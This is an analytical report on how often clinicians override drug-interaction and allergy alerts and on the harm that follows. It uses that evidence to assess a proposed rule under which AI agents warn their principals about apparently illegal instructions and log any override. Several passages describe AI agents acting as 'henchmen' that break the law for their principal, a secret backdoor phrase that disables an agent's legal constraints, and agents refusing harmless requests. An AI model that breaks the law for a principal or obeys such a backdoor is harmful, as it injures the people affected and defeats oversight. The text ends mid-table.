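# Overrides of clinical decision-support alerts and what they predict about overriding an AI agent's legal warnings

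## How a clinical alert works and why it is compared with an AI agent's legal warning

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings as they work. The most familiar example is the drug interaction alert, which warns that two drugs ordered for the same patient may be harmful together. Hospitals and clinics use these alerts to prevent adverse drug events, which are harms to patients caused by drugs. Such events account for 39 percent of all adverse events among hospital inpatients, and an estimated 27 percent of them are preventable, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

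The alerts spread through American medicine after a 2009 law gave hospitals and doctors incentives to adopt certified electronic health records. The programme's second stage required participants to keep drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks switched on. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59 to 97 percent.

A clinical alert usually leaves the decision to the clinician, who can *override* it, meaning go ahead with the action despite the warning. Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts, sometimes for good reasons based on information the software doesn't have.

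Lawmakers could write the same arrangement into rules for AI agents. If a person gave an agent an instruction that appeared illegal, the agent would warn them, they could proceed anyway, and a log would record their decision. Medicine has long experience with warnings that people can overrule, so it is an obvious place to look for evidence on whether this would work.

### The drug pair

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because an irregular heartbeat or artificial heart valve puts her at risk of dangerous clots. She develops a urinary tract infection, and her doctor orders the combination antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim).

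Warfarin slows clotting by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to activate vitamin K. The body uses active vitamin K to make working forms of four clotting factors (II, VII, IX and X). The safe dose range is narrow, because too little warfarin leaves the patient at risk of clots and too much can cause bleeding. Doctors therefore regularly measure the patient's international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as clotting slows. A usual target is between 2 and 3.

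According to *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023), the antibiotic probably upsets this balance in two ways. It inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, so the same daily dose has a stronger effect. It also disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K. *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim* (Malone, Horn and colleagues), a decision table for this pair, adds that the antibiotic can also push warfarin off the blood proteins that bind it.

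The evidence on bleeding is observational, but it consistently links the antibiotic to a higher risk. Vega and colleagues summarise a study of older patients on long-term warfarin, in which a prescription for the antibiotic in the previous two weeks was associated with nearly four times the odds of hospital admission for bleeding in the upper digestive tract (odds ratio 3.84). Infection itself might disturb clotting, so the comparison with other antibiotics is more informative. The odds ratio was still 2.80 when compared with amoxicillin or ampicillin. In another study in the same review, the odds ratio for bleeding was 1.46 in the first five days after the prescription, 2.54 on days 6 to 10, and 2.04 on days 11 to 15. It then fell to 1.18, which is too close to 1 to count as a clear increase.

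A doctor who has a reason to prefer Bactrim can still prescribe it with warfarin and manage the risk. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes a label for Bactrim that lists warfarin among the interactions and calls for monitoring the patient's clotting. Malone and colleagues advise more frequent INR tests and changing the warfarin dose if necessary. Overriding the alert may therefore be good medicine if a prompt blood test follows, but without that test it may put the patient in hospital.

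### From order to log

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the whole sequence in unusual detail. The study covered alerts from 2009 to 2011 at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston. Partners HealthCare, which owned the practices, had built the software itself. Most American hospitals now buy theirs from vendors, according to AHRQ. Screens and wording will therefore differ elsewhere.

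The doctor enters the order for the antibiotic. The software compares it with the patient's active medication list and looks for a matching rule in a *knowledge base*, which at Partners held about 5,000 interaction rules. Partners took the rules from commercial databases, and its own committee reviewed and approved them. The rule for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole matches, and an alert fires. An alert can be wrong if the medication list is out of date. In four of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined, the prescriber wrote that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs.

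What happens next depends on the severity level of the alert. Partners used three:

- Level 1 covered life-threatening interactions. The prescriber had to discontinue the interacting drug before going any further.
- Level 2 covered interactions likely to cause serious injury. The prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert.
- Level 3 covered less serious interactions. The warning appeared without stopping the work.

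Level 1 and Level 2 alerts are *interruptive alerts*, which halt the task until the user responds. A Level 2 alert is a *soft stop*, which the user can override alone, sometimes only after giving a reason. A Level 1 alert is a *hard stop*, which the user cannot override alone. Some hard stops let the user continue after involving another person. In an example from *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a prescriber must first consult a pharmacist or a medical specialist.

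Studies are difficult to compare because the terms are not standardized, and an alert called a "hard stop" in one hospital may be called a soft stop in another. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a scoping review, distinguishes hard from soft stops in much the same way. But *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing, which would include every Level 2 alert at Partners.

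Severity levels also vary. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that the lack of common criteria often leads to different judgments of how serious an interaction is. The study's expert panel settled on five criteria: the severity of the harm, its probability, the clinical implications, the patient's characteristics and the strength of the evidence. Partners treated the warfarin pair as Level 2, and it accounted for 14 of the 496 overridden Level 2 alerts that Slight and colleagues sampled.

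So the doctor in the example meets a soft stop. The message names the interaction, recommends a course of action (often to avoid using the two drugs together) and links to a longer reference text. If she cancels, the order disappears. If she overrides, she must first choose an *override reason*, the coded or free-text explanation that a user gives in order to proceed. The Partners list had five entries:

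- the prescriber will do the monitoring that the alert advises
- the prescriber will change the dose as the alert advises
- the patient has taken both drugs together before without trouble
- no other drug would be a reasonable choice
- some other reason, with a box for free text

The software also offers her the follow-up laboratory tests, so a doctor who plans to check the INR can order the test immediately. Lists like this are still in use, and the reasons on them vary with the subject of the alert. For a warning about blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes reasons such as planning to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient, plus a button that postpones the reminder until the next visit.

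In the last step, the system records the override. For each override, Slight and colleagues could download the patient's name and record number, both drugs, the date of the alert, the practice, the prescriber's name and identification number, and the reason. A *logged override* in this sense is a record of who made the decision, when, and the reason given.

Two of the five reasons are promises, though, and the log doesn't record whether the doctor kept them. To find out whether a doctor who said she would monitor the patient had done so, the researchers had to check the patient's chart. For warfarin, they counted the promise as kept if she ordered an INR test within three weeks. That window is generous for this pair of drugs, because the bleeding risk peaks in the second week.

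### Law-following AI and the logged override

On the legal side of the comparison, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law in high-stakes settings, with no override. The agent would refuse both when its *principal*, the person or organisation that gives it instructions, tells it to break the law and when breaking the law is the easiest way to carry out a lawful instruction. The paper defines AI agents as AI systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, but accepts that a statute would need a less demanding definition. It calls an agent without this design an "AI henchman", meaning one that is loyal to its principal and willing to break the law whenever that serves the principal's interests.

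*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version of the argument for law-following AI, makes its strongest case for agents used by government. Human officials may refuse an illegal order because they fear prosecution, but that threat doesn't work on an AI agent. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy because immunity doctrines protect the government and its officials. The paper therefore calls for proof that AI agents follow the law before they are deployed, and suggests that Congress make this proof a condition of the money that agencies spend on them. It takes no strong position on private users.

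In their proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues care most about constitutional law, central parts of the criminal law and basic tort law. They are open to an agent sometimes taking an action that it judges may be illegal, but they have not settled how it should form that judgment. An agent that relies on its own reading of the law may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them, while one that predicts what a court would decide has little basis for a prediction when the rule is unlikely ever to come before a court.

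More than forty scholars discussed these questions at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives "law-following AI" three related meanings: agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, the policy of requiring such agents in certain settings, and the research field that covers both. Much of the discussion concerned the drawbacks of strict enforcement. Even drivers who support the traffic laws tend to resent a system that enforces them without exception. Developers also have to avoid both refusing harmless requests and helping with destructive ones, and how well they do this may determine whether users accept the constraint as legitimate.

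One response to these worries would be a softer rule under which the agent gives its principal a *legal warning*, a notice that an instructed or planned action appears illegal. The principal may then drop the action or proceed, and the system records who proceeded, when and usually why. A legislature, an agency or a company could write such a rule. Neither O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's article nor the workshop proceedings sets one out, so it should not be attributed to the people who proposed law-following AI.

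The override option has some appeal because it lets a human correct an agent that is wrong about the law or unaware of a fact that makes the action lawful. Investigators can also start from the name in the log. Workshop participants discussed ways to record an agent's reasoning for a similar purpose because, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues explain, attributing liability for a decision requires some understanding of why the agent made it.

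The objection to a logged override is that the illegal action still happens. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan regard a related feature, a hidden "backdoor" that lets a user switch off the legal constraints with a secret phrase, as a plain defect. A logged override is at least open and leaves a record. But the record deters people only if somebody can act on it, and the immunities that make lawsuits a weak remedy against government would also make the log a weaker deterrent.

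Suppose a police supervisor tells an AI agent to break into a suspect's phone. Under the softer rule, the steps would correspond to the clinical ones as follows.

| Step | Drug interaction alert | Legal warning with logged override |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Doctor orders the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin | Supervisor tells the agent to search the phone |
| Check | Software looks for the pair among fixed rules | Agent reasons about the law and applies it to the plan |
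| Severity | The matching rule carries a preset level | Agent grades the apparent offence, or its developer has fixed a grade |
| Message | Screen names the interaction and recommends a course | Agent warns that the search appears illegal without a warrant |
| Choice | Cancel the order or override | Withdraw the instruction or override |
| Reason | Doctor picks a coded reason or types one | Supervisor gives one, for instance that a judge has issued a warrant |
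| Log | Prescriber, patient, drugs, date, reason | Supervisor, instruction, warning, time, reason |

The two columns differ most at the check, where the clinical system matches a pair of drug names and the AI agent has to interpret a statute. An override may also mean something different in law than in medicine, but in both columns the action goes ahead if the doctor or supervisor insists. Any protection therefore has to come from the warning, which may change that person's mind, or from the log, which may make them think about who will read it.

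The number of overrides alone cannot show whether a warning plus a log stops the harmful cases. An override of the warfarin alert counts the same whether the doctor tests the patient's blood four days later or forgets to.

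## How often alerts are overridden, how often wrongly, and with what harm

The *override rate* is the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override. A hospital can calculate it from the alert log without opening patients' charts, which probably explains why researchers report it far more often than harm. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), covers 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Of these, 25 reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts, but only five examined clinical outcomes.

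### Override rates since 2000

Override rates were already high in 2000, when Weingart and colleagues studied primary care doctors for three months (published 2003). The doctors overrode 91.2 percent of drug-allergy alerts and 94.6 percent of interaction alerts, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System* (Poly, Islam and Li) cites a 2006 review of the early literature by van der Sijs and colleagues for the claim that clinicians override up to 96 percent of alerts. That figure is a maximum, not an average.

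The 2020 review by Poly and colleagues covers 23 studies, with average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The 46.2 percent figure is doubtful because the review's table attributes it to a study whose own paper gives a different rate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) reports 73.3 percent. The next lowest rate that the review gives for a whole study is 52.6 percent.

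Two meta-analyses pool override rates for drug interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports a pooled rate of 90 percent across 16 articles (95 percent confidence interval 85 to 95). O'Sullivan and colleagues found a rate of 79.8 percent (73.0 to 86.7). Both averages are poor guides to any single hospital because rates varied widely between studies, and the confidence intervals describe only the precision of the averages. The individual studies in O'Sullivan's review ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. In the 2024 analysis, I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 100 percent.

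There is little sign that override rates have fallen. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020. Doctors overrode 92 percent of them.

### Why the rates differ

Override rates depend partly on the type of alert. In a study of outpatients that Nanji and colleagues published in 2014, doctors overrode 85.0 percent of *formulary* alerts, which suggest a drug from an approved list in place of the one ordered, but only 28.6 percent of alerts about duplicate drugs. Poly and colleagues tabulate both figures, which cover the same three years. A hospital that shows many formulary alerts may therefore have a higher override rate than one that shows few, even if doctors at both respond to each type of alert the same way.

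The severity of the possible harm also matters, though less reliably. AHRQ's patient-safety website, PSNet (2019), describes a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings in which clinicians overrode 81 percent of warnings for inpatients and 77 percent for outpatients. The table by Poly and colleagues includes a study restricted to anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, with lower override rates of 46 percent for inpatients and 68.8 percent for outpatients. But in another study in the table, doctors overrode 95.6 percent of interaction alerts and 96 percent of alerts for *major* interactions, so severity made no visible difference there.

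Override rates may also exclude the most serious alerts. An override rate for Level 2 alerts at Partners, for example, leaves out alerts for life-threatening interactions, which prescribers there could not override.

Override rates also vary by setting. In one hospital in the same review, doctors overrode 94 percent of warnings about contraindicated drug pairs in the emergency department and 57 percent on the general wards. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in another emergency department, where doctors overrode 63.8 percent. Residents, who are doctors still in training, overrode 64.2 percent and senior faculty 55.9 percent. Doctors overrode 57.1 percent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6 percent for the least ill. The differences by seniority and by severity of illness remained after the researchers adjusted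 for other factors.

The number of alerts varies even more than the rate at which prescribers override them. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 38 alerts per 100 drugs ordered for outpatients and 323 per 100 for inpatients. Prescribers overrode 95 percent of the 4.4 million alerts. Most studies, like this one, draw on alert logs, but for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts.

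A hospital's override rate can change greatly when it changes software. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one in 2015. Poly and colleagues list studies of its intensive care units from before and after the change. Between 2009–2011 and 2016–2017, the override rate rose from 56.3 to 91.9 percent for interaction alerts and from 46.3 to 83.6 percent for allergy alerts. The new system showed about five times as many alerts and lacked the adjustments that staff had made to the old one. But the rate for geriatric alerts, which concern drugs that are risky for older patients, fell from 87.1 to 2.3 percent.

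Some of the variation comes from how researchers count overrides. Suppose ten orders each trigger an alert. The doctor cancels five and goes ahead with the rest, and each of those five triggers the same alert three more times as it is renewed, with the alert overridden each time. A researcher who counts orders reports an override rate of 50 percent. Counting every appearance of the alert instead gives 20 overrides out of 25, or 80 percent.

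Researchers also disagree about what counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, even though the log recorded the first alert as accepted, because many doctors who dropped an order after an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The same researchers' earlier study used only the log, which would have missed these cases.

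### How reviewers decide that an override was a mistake

An *inappropriate override* is one that experts later judge to have been a mistake. The procedure is much the same across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. A group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses draws up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines, earlier papers and their own experience, and revises them until everyone agrees. Reviewers, often pharmacists, then apply the criteria to each override. They check whether the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and whether the patient's chart supports it, using details such as the dose, kidney function or earlier prescriptions for the same drugs. If two reviewers disagree, they discuss the case until they agree.

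Many overrides are plainly right. In the later Brigham study, alerts about two anticoagulants (drugs that slow clotting) often fired while a doctor was switching a patient from one to the other, because the software still counted the old drug as active. Reviewers also accepted overrides for patients receiving a drug only for comfort, if the dose was reasonable.

Reviewers who share a set of criteria rarely disagree. *Kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when two reviewers always agree, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. But two pharmacists who apply the same mistaken rule can agree and both be wrong. Reviewers also rely on the chart, so they may count an override as wrong when the doctor had a good reason but didn't record it.

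The share of overrides judged appropriate can vary considerably with the choice of cases and criteria. *Renal* alerts, which suggest a different drug or dose for patients with poor kidney function, are an example. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers these alerts over the same three years as Nanji's 2014 outpatient study, and Nanji worked on both. The override rates were nearly identical, at 78.2 and 78.0 percent. But according to the table by Poly and colleagues, reviewers judged 29.4 percent of the overrides appropriate in Cho's study and 12 percent in Nanji's.

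The next table gives the ranges for each type of alert. Poly and colleagues' summary does not always match the individual studies they list, so the last two columns show both.

| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate (summary) | Overrides judged appropriate (individual studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% | 0–84% |
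| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Geriatric | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% | 14.3–57% |
| Renal | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% | 12–87.5% |

Most overrides of allergy alerts are appropriate, often because the patient has already taken the drug without trouble. For drug interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides varies widely between studies. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2 percent of their sample of overrides in Boston primary care appropriate. The lowest figure, zero, comes from a study of overrides for which clinicians had given "inaccurate warning" as their reason. It included only 15 interaction overrides, and reviewers judged all of them inappropriate.

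The share of renal alert overrides judged appropriate varies widely, more because of differences in software than in doctors. At the Brigham's intensive care units, reviewers judged 27 percent of renal overrides appropriate under the old system and 87.5 percent under the new one. Half of the renal overrides in the later study involved electrolytes such as potassium chloride, for which the old system had no alerts. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. A high share of appropriate overrides therefore partly reflects how many alerts were not worth showing.

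In Nanji's two studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. The 2014 paper examined 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders, according to the National Academy of Medicine's summary, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Reviewers judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate on average, but the share ranged from 12 percent for renal alerts to 92 percent for allergy alerts.

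The inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. By the reviewers' criteria, about 60 percent of overrides were appropriate. That share was 98 percent for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5 percent for allergy alerts, 26.4 percent for suggestions based on the patient's age, and 2.2 percent for suggestions based on kidney function. The override rate counted all of these overrides equally, even though those of kidney-function suggestions were almost always mistakes and those of duplicate-drug alerts almost never were.

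### Mistaken overrides per 1,000 alerts

A better measure combines the two rates:

mistaken overrides per 1,000 alerts = 1,000 × override rate × share of overrides judged inappropriate

MedGuard warns doctors when a drug does not suit a disease on the patient's record. Poly and colleagues studied its use for outpatients at a university hospital in Taipei in January 2021. The software raised 1,409 alerts on about 52,650 prescriptions, and doctors overrode 545 of the alerts (38.7 percent). That is an excellent result by the usual measure, the override rate, but when pharmacists reviewed 500 of the overrides, they judged only 11 (2.2 percent) appropriate.

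*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) covers alerts that warned intensive care staff when an order exceeded the maximum dose by 5 percent or more. Staff overrode 93.0 percent of the alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8 percent of the overrides appropriate. The table also includes the inpatient allergy warnings that AHRQ PSNet describes, where reviewers accepted more than 96 percent of the overrides.

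| Alerts | Overrides per 1,000 alerts | Share judged inappropriate | Mistaken overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuard, Taipei outpatients | 387 | 97.8% | 378 |
| Dose alerts, intensive care | 930 | 11.2% | 104 |
| Allergy alerts, inpatients | 810 | under 4% | fewer than 33 |

Ranking the three systems by override rate would put MedGuard first, because its rate was by far the lowest, but it had more than three times as many mistaken overrides as either of the others.

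The MedGuard figure needs some caution. All three researchers list an affiliation with AESOP Technology, whose website the paper gives for the product, and two of them reviewed the overrides. The company makes the software, so it has an interest in a finding that doctors are wrong to ignore it. The paper also gives two sample sizes, 250 overrides in the methods and 500 in the results.

Some of the overrides may reflect incomplete paperwork more than dangerous prescribing. In one example from the paper, a doctor ordered amlodipine, a drug for angina and high blood pressure, for a 69-year-old man with a neck disorder and a narrowed carotid artery. MedGuard warned that the drug did not suit the narrowed artery. The man may have had high blood pressure that nobody listed on the prescription.

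Even a large correction would not change the ranking, however. If half of the overrides counted as mistakes only reflected gaps in the record, MedGuard would still have 189 mistaken overrides per 1,000 alerts. Its rate would fall to the intensive care unit's 104 only if about 27 percent of its overrides were inappropriate, instead of 98 percent.

Acceptance rates can mislead in the same way. Summed across departments, the MedGuard paper's figures show that doctors accepted 643 alerts but changed the drug after only 72, about 5 percent of all alerts. They prescribed the drug anyway after the other 571 accepted alerts. Another 221 alerts are listed in the totals as neither accepted nor overridden. Poly and colleagues treat the acceptance figures as a success, but concede that the system needs to win more trust from doctors who accept an alert and change nothing.

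A log of overridden legal warnings would not be enough on its own to judge whether the overrides were wrong. Someone who knows the law would have to review a sample of the cases, as pharmacists do with charts.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Reviewers judge the decision to override, but a bad decision often harms nobody. Researchers have to follow up after the override to find out how often patients are harmed.

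Wong and colleagues examined 1,418 overrides of dose alerts for 755 patients and searched the charts for adverse drug events in cases where the patient received the drug. They found 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

Wong also led the later Brigham study, which covered dose, allergy, interaction, geriatric and renal alerts in six intensive care units. Poly and colleagues report that it found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, an inappropriate override was associated with about six times the odds of an adverse drug event (odds ratio 6.14). It was also associated with 2.25 extra days in intensive care. The gap was widest for renal alerts, with 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones.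 For interaction alerts, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0. Poly and colleagues list three other studies, including Weingart's, that linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

This is decent evidence that the reviewers had identified a real difference between overrides, because the specialists who looked for harm did not know which overrides their colleagues had judged inappropriate. It is weaker evidence that the overrides caused the harm. Of the 56 adverse events in the Brigham study, the specialists classed only four as definite. The other 52 had another possible explanation. Delirium, for example, might have come from the drug or from the illness. The researchers also counted an abnormal heart tracing, a corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds, as an adverse event in itself, which some other studies would not have done.

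One patient in the study had a dangerously long QT interval on admission. A doctor overrode an interaction alert to add trazodone to the patient's existing ritonavir. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The specialists could conclude only that the override was possibly related.

The specialists looked for harm after 1,636 of the 2,448 overridden orders, because the rest never led to a dose. Appropriate overrides far outnumbered inappropriate ones in that group, and the published rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the 56 recorded events followed overrides that reviewers had called appropriate. Eliminating every inappropriate override would therefore not have prevented most of the events, even if those overrides caused all of the harm that followed them.

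Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, tried to work out what inappropriate overrides cost American hospitals in a year. They began with 40,990 adult inpatients at the Brigham, who had about 1.6 million medication orders between them, and scaled the orders up to the country's 29.7 million adult hospital discharges in 2014. Their basic model then runs as follows:

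1. Hospitals generated 78.8 million medication alerts.
2. Clinicians inappropriately overrode 5.5 million of them, or about 7 percent of all alerts.
3. Those overrides led to about 196,600 adverse drug events, or 3.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides.
4. Treating the events cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion, which works out at roughly $4,400 to $9,200 each.

The result depends on treating one Boston teaching hospital as representative of the whole country and on rates from earlier studies. In the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of alerts, and about 40 percent of overrides were inappropriate. That is about 29 percent of all alerts, although the two figures may not cover quite the same mix of alert types. If the model used 29 percent instead of 7 percent, the estimate would be about 23 million inappropriate overrides, and the estimated cost would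 rise fourfold.

The third step could instead inflate the estimate, because it attributes the adverse events to the override when some of the patients would have been harmed anyway. But Slight and colleagues also left out lawsuits and the cost of the injuries to the patients themselves. The total is rough, but it shows that the problem could plausibly cost a billion dollars a year. In the same model, clinicians and pharmacists spend 175,000 hours a year responding to alerts, or only about eight seconds per alert, at a cost of $16.9 million.

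### Whether the alerts prevent harm

Studies of overrides compare one group of overrides with another, but finding out whether alerts protect patients requires comparing care with alerts and care without them. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for such comparisons from 1990 to the end of 2024. They found only seven randomised trials and one prospective cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total, even though much of the medical world uses this software every day.

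The alerts changed what clinicians prescribed, but the odds ratio of 2.08 had a confidence interval from 1.01 to 4.27, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. The alerts did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were supposed to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34).

Interaction alerts may still be useful. The interval is compatible with a 44 percent reduction in the odds of an adverse interaction, which would be well worth having, but also with a 34 percent increase. Deaths were slightly more common with alerts (0.14 percent of patients, against 0.07 percent without them), but they were so rare that chance could easily explain the difference. The interval for deaths ran from 0.88 to 4.29. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that the evidence still suggests no major benefit for the outcomes that matter to patients.

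The result also does not contradict the intensive care studies. About 104 of every 1,000 dose alerts were overridden inappropriately, which would produce about five adverse events at the rate of 5.0 per 100 overrides. At the lower rate of 1.3 per 100, the same cases would produce between one and two. Turning every mistaken override into a sound decision would therefore prevent fewer than four events per 1,000 alerts, even among some of the sickest patients in a hospital. The effect could be smaller in ordinary wards and clinics, and a trial would need a very large number of patients to detect it.

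Another recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable. It examined 69 studies published since 2009. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them, and 7 of the 10 studies that measured patient outcomes also found a benefit. But the review includes studies without random assignment, and it covers prescribing alerts in general, whereas Holbrook's covers only interactions. Counting favourable studies also gives a small benefit the same weight as a large one, and it does not show how many patients avoided harm.

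The two reviews found that alerts can change prescriptions, but that far fewer researchers have checked what happens to the patient. AHRQ, which looked at medication software more broadly, similarly found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with decision support reduce medication errors, and weak evidence that they prevent adverse drug events. It also found that researchers generally measured the benefits in one set of studies and the harms, such as inappropriate overrides, in another. The settings of these studies differed too much to calculate a net benefit.

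## Why people stop reading warnings

Researchers often blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*, a declining response to alerts that they attribute to the alerts' number, repetition or irrelevance. The term covers three explanations that lead to different predictions.

One explanation for overrides is that most alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so overriding them is reasonable. If so, we would expect clinicians to override the poor alerts and heed the good ones, and the override rate to fall once a hospital removes the poor ones.

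Another explanation is that repetition dulls attention, even to correct alerts. If so, clinicians should respond well to a new alert at first and less well over the following months, even if its accuracy stays the same.

Alternatively, clinicians may be too busy to read the alerts. If so, the busiest clinicians should override the most, and each clinician should override more on hectic days than on quiet ones, however good the alerts are.

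More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A doctor who learns that an alert is usually wrong may sensibly stop reading it, and then miss it when it is right.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

How often an alert is right depends on three quantities. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of safe orders that don't. The *base rate* (p) is the share of all orders that are dangerous. Together they give the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem:

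PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all orders that are dangerous and trigger an alert. The denominator adds the share that are safe but trigger one by mistake.

Suppose that 1 percent of orders are dangerous, and that the software has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those trigger an alert. The other 9,900 are safe, but 10 percent of them, or 990, also trigger an alert. The PPV is therefore 95 out of 1,085, or about 9 percent, so most alerts are false even though the software sounds accurate.

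Most alerts are false alarms because safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among the safe orders produces far more alerts than all the dangerous orders. Catching the last five dangerous orders would raise the share of alerts that are correct (the PPV) only to 9.2 percent. Raising the specificity to 99 percent would cut the false alarms from 990 to 99 and lift the PPV to about 49 percent. But if only one order in 1,000 were dangerous, the PPV would drop back to about 9 percent even at that specificity. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI agent's legal warnings if only one instruction in 1,000 were illegal.

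If only 9 percent of alerts are warranted (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 9 percent), a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would still override 91 percent of them. This is close to the pooled rate of 90 percent in the 2024 meta-analysis of drug interaction alerts. A high override rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that clinicians have stopped reading alerts. A clinician who overrode every alert without reading it would have an override rate only nine points higher, but would miss every danger the software caught.

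Real interaction alerts may have an even lower PPV than this if a "real problem" means actual harm. Westbrook and Baysari (2019), in *Nudging hospitals towards evidence‐based decision support for medication management*, describe their group's review of 27 studies of drug interactions in hospitals. About a third of patients on general wards and two-thirds of those in intensive care had a potential interaction. Only four of the studies looked at actual harm or at whether harm was likely for the particular patient. In that small sample, about 2 percent of interactions were linked to any harm, and the harm was generally mild. Software that only matches drug names would issue an alert for every one of these interactions, so about 49 of every 50 alerts would be for interactions not linked to harm.

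But that standard is too strict for many alerts. The warfarin alert is useful if it prompts a blood test, even if the patient would never have bled. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines the PPV as the share of alerts that were supposed to fire. By that definition, the warfarin alert is correct whenever the patient is taking both drugs. A PPV therefore means little unless the researcher says what counts as a real problem.

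Irrelevant alerts probably explain a large share of overrides, but not all. In Nanji's inpatient study, reviewers judged about 40 percent of overrides inappropriate. Prescribers at Partners overrode important alerts even though a committee had vetted the rules.

### Repetition and workload

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared repetition and workload as possible causes. They followed 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts, and 1.27 million reminders for things like vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests. The reminders usually popped up when clinicians opened a patient's record.

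The researchers measured workload by the number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

| Clinician's characteristic | Acceptance, above-median clinicians | Acceptance, below-median clinicians | Change in acceptance after adjustment |
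|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% | No clear change |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
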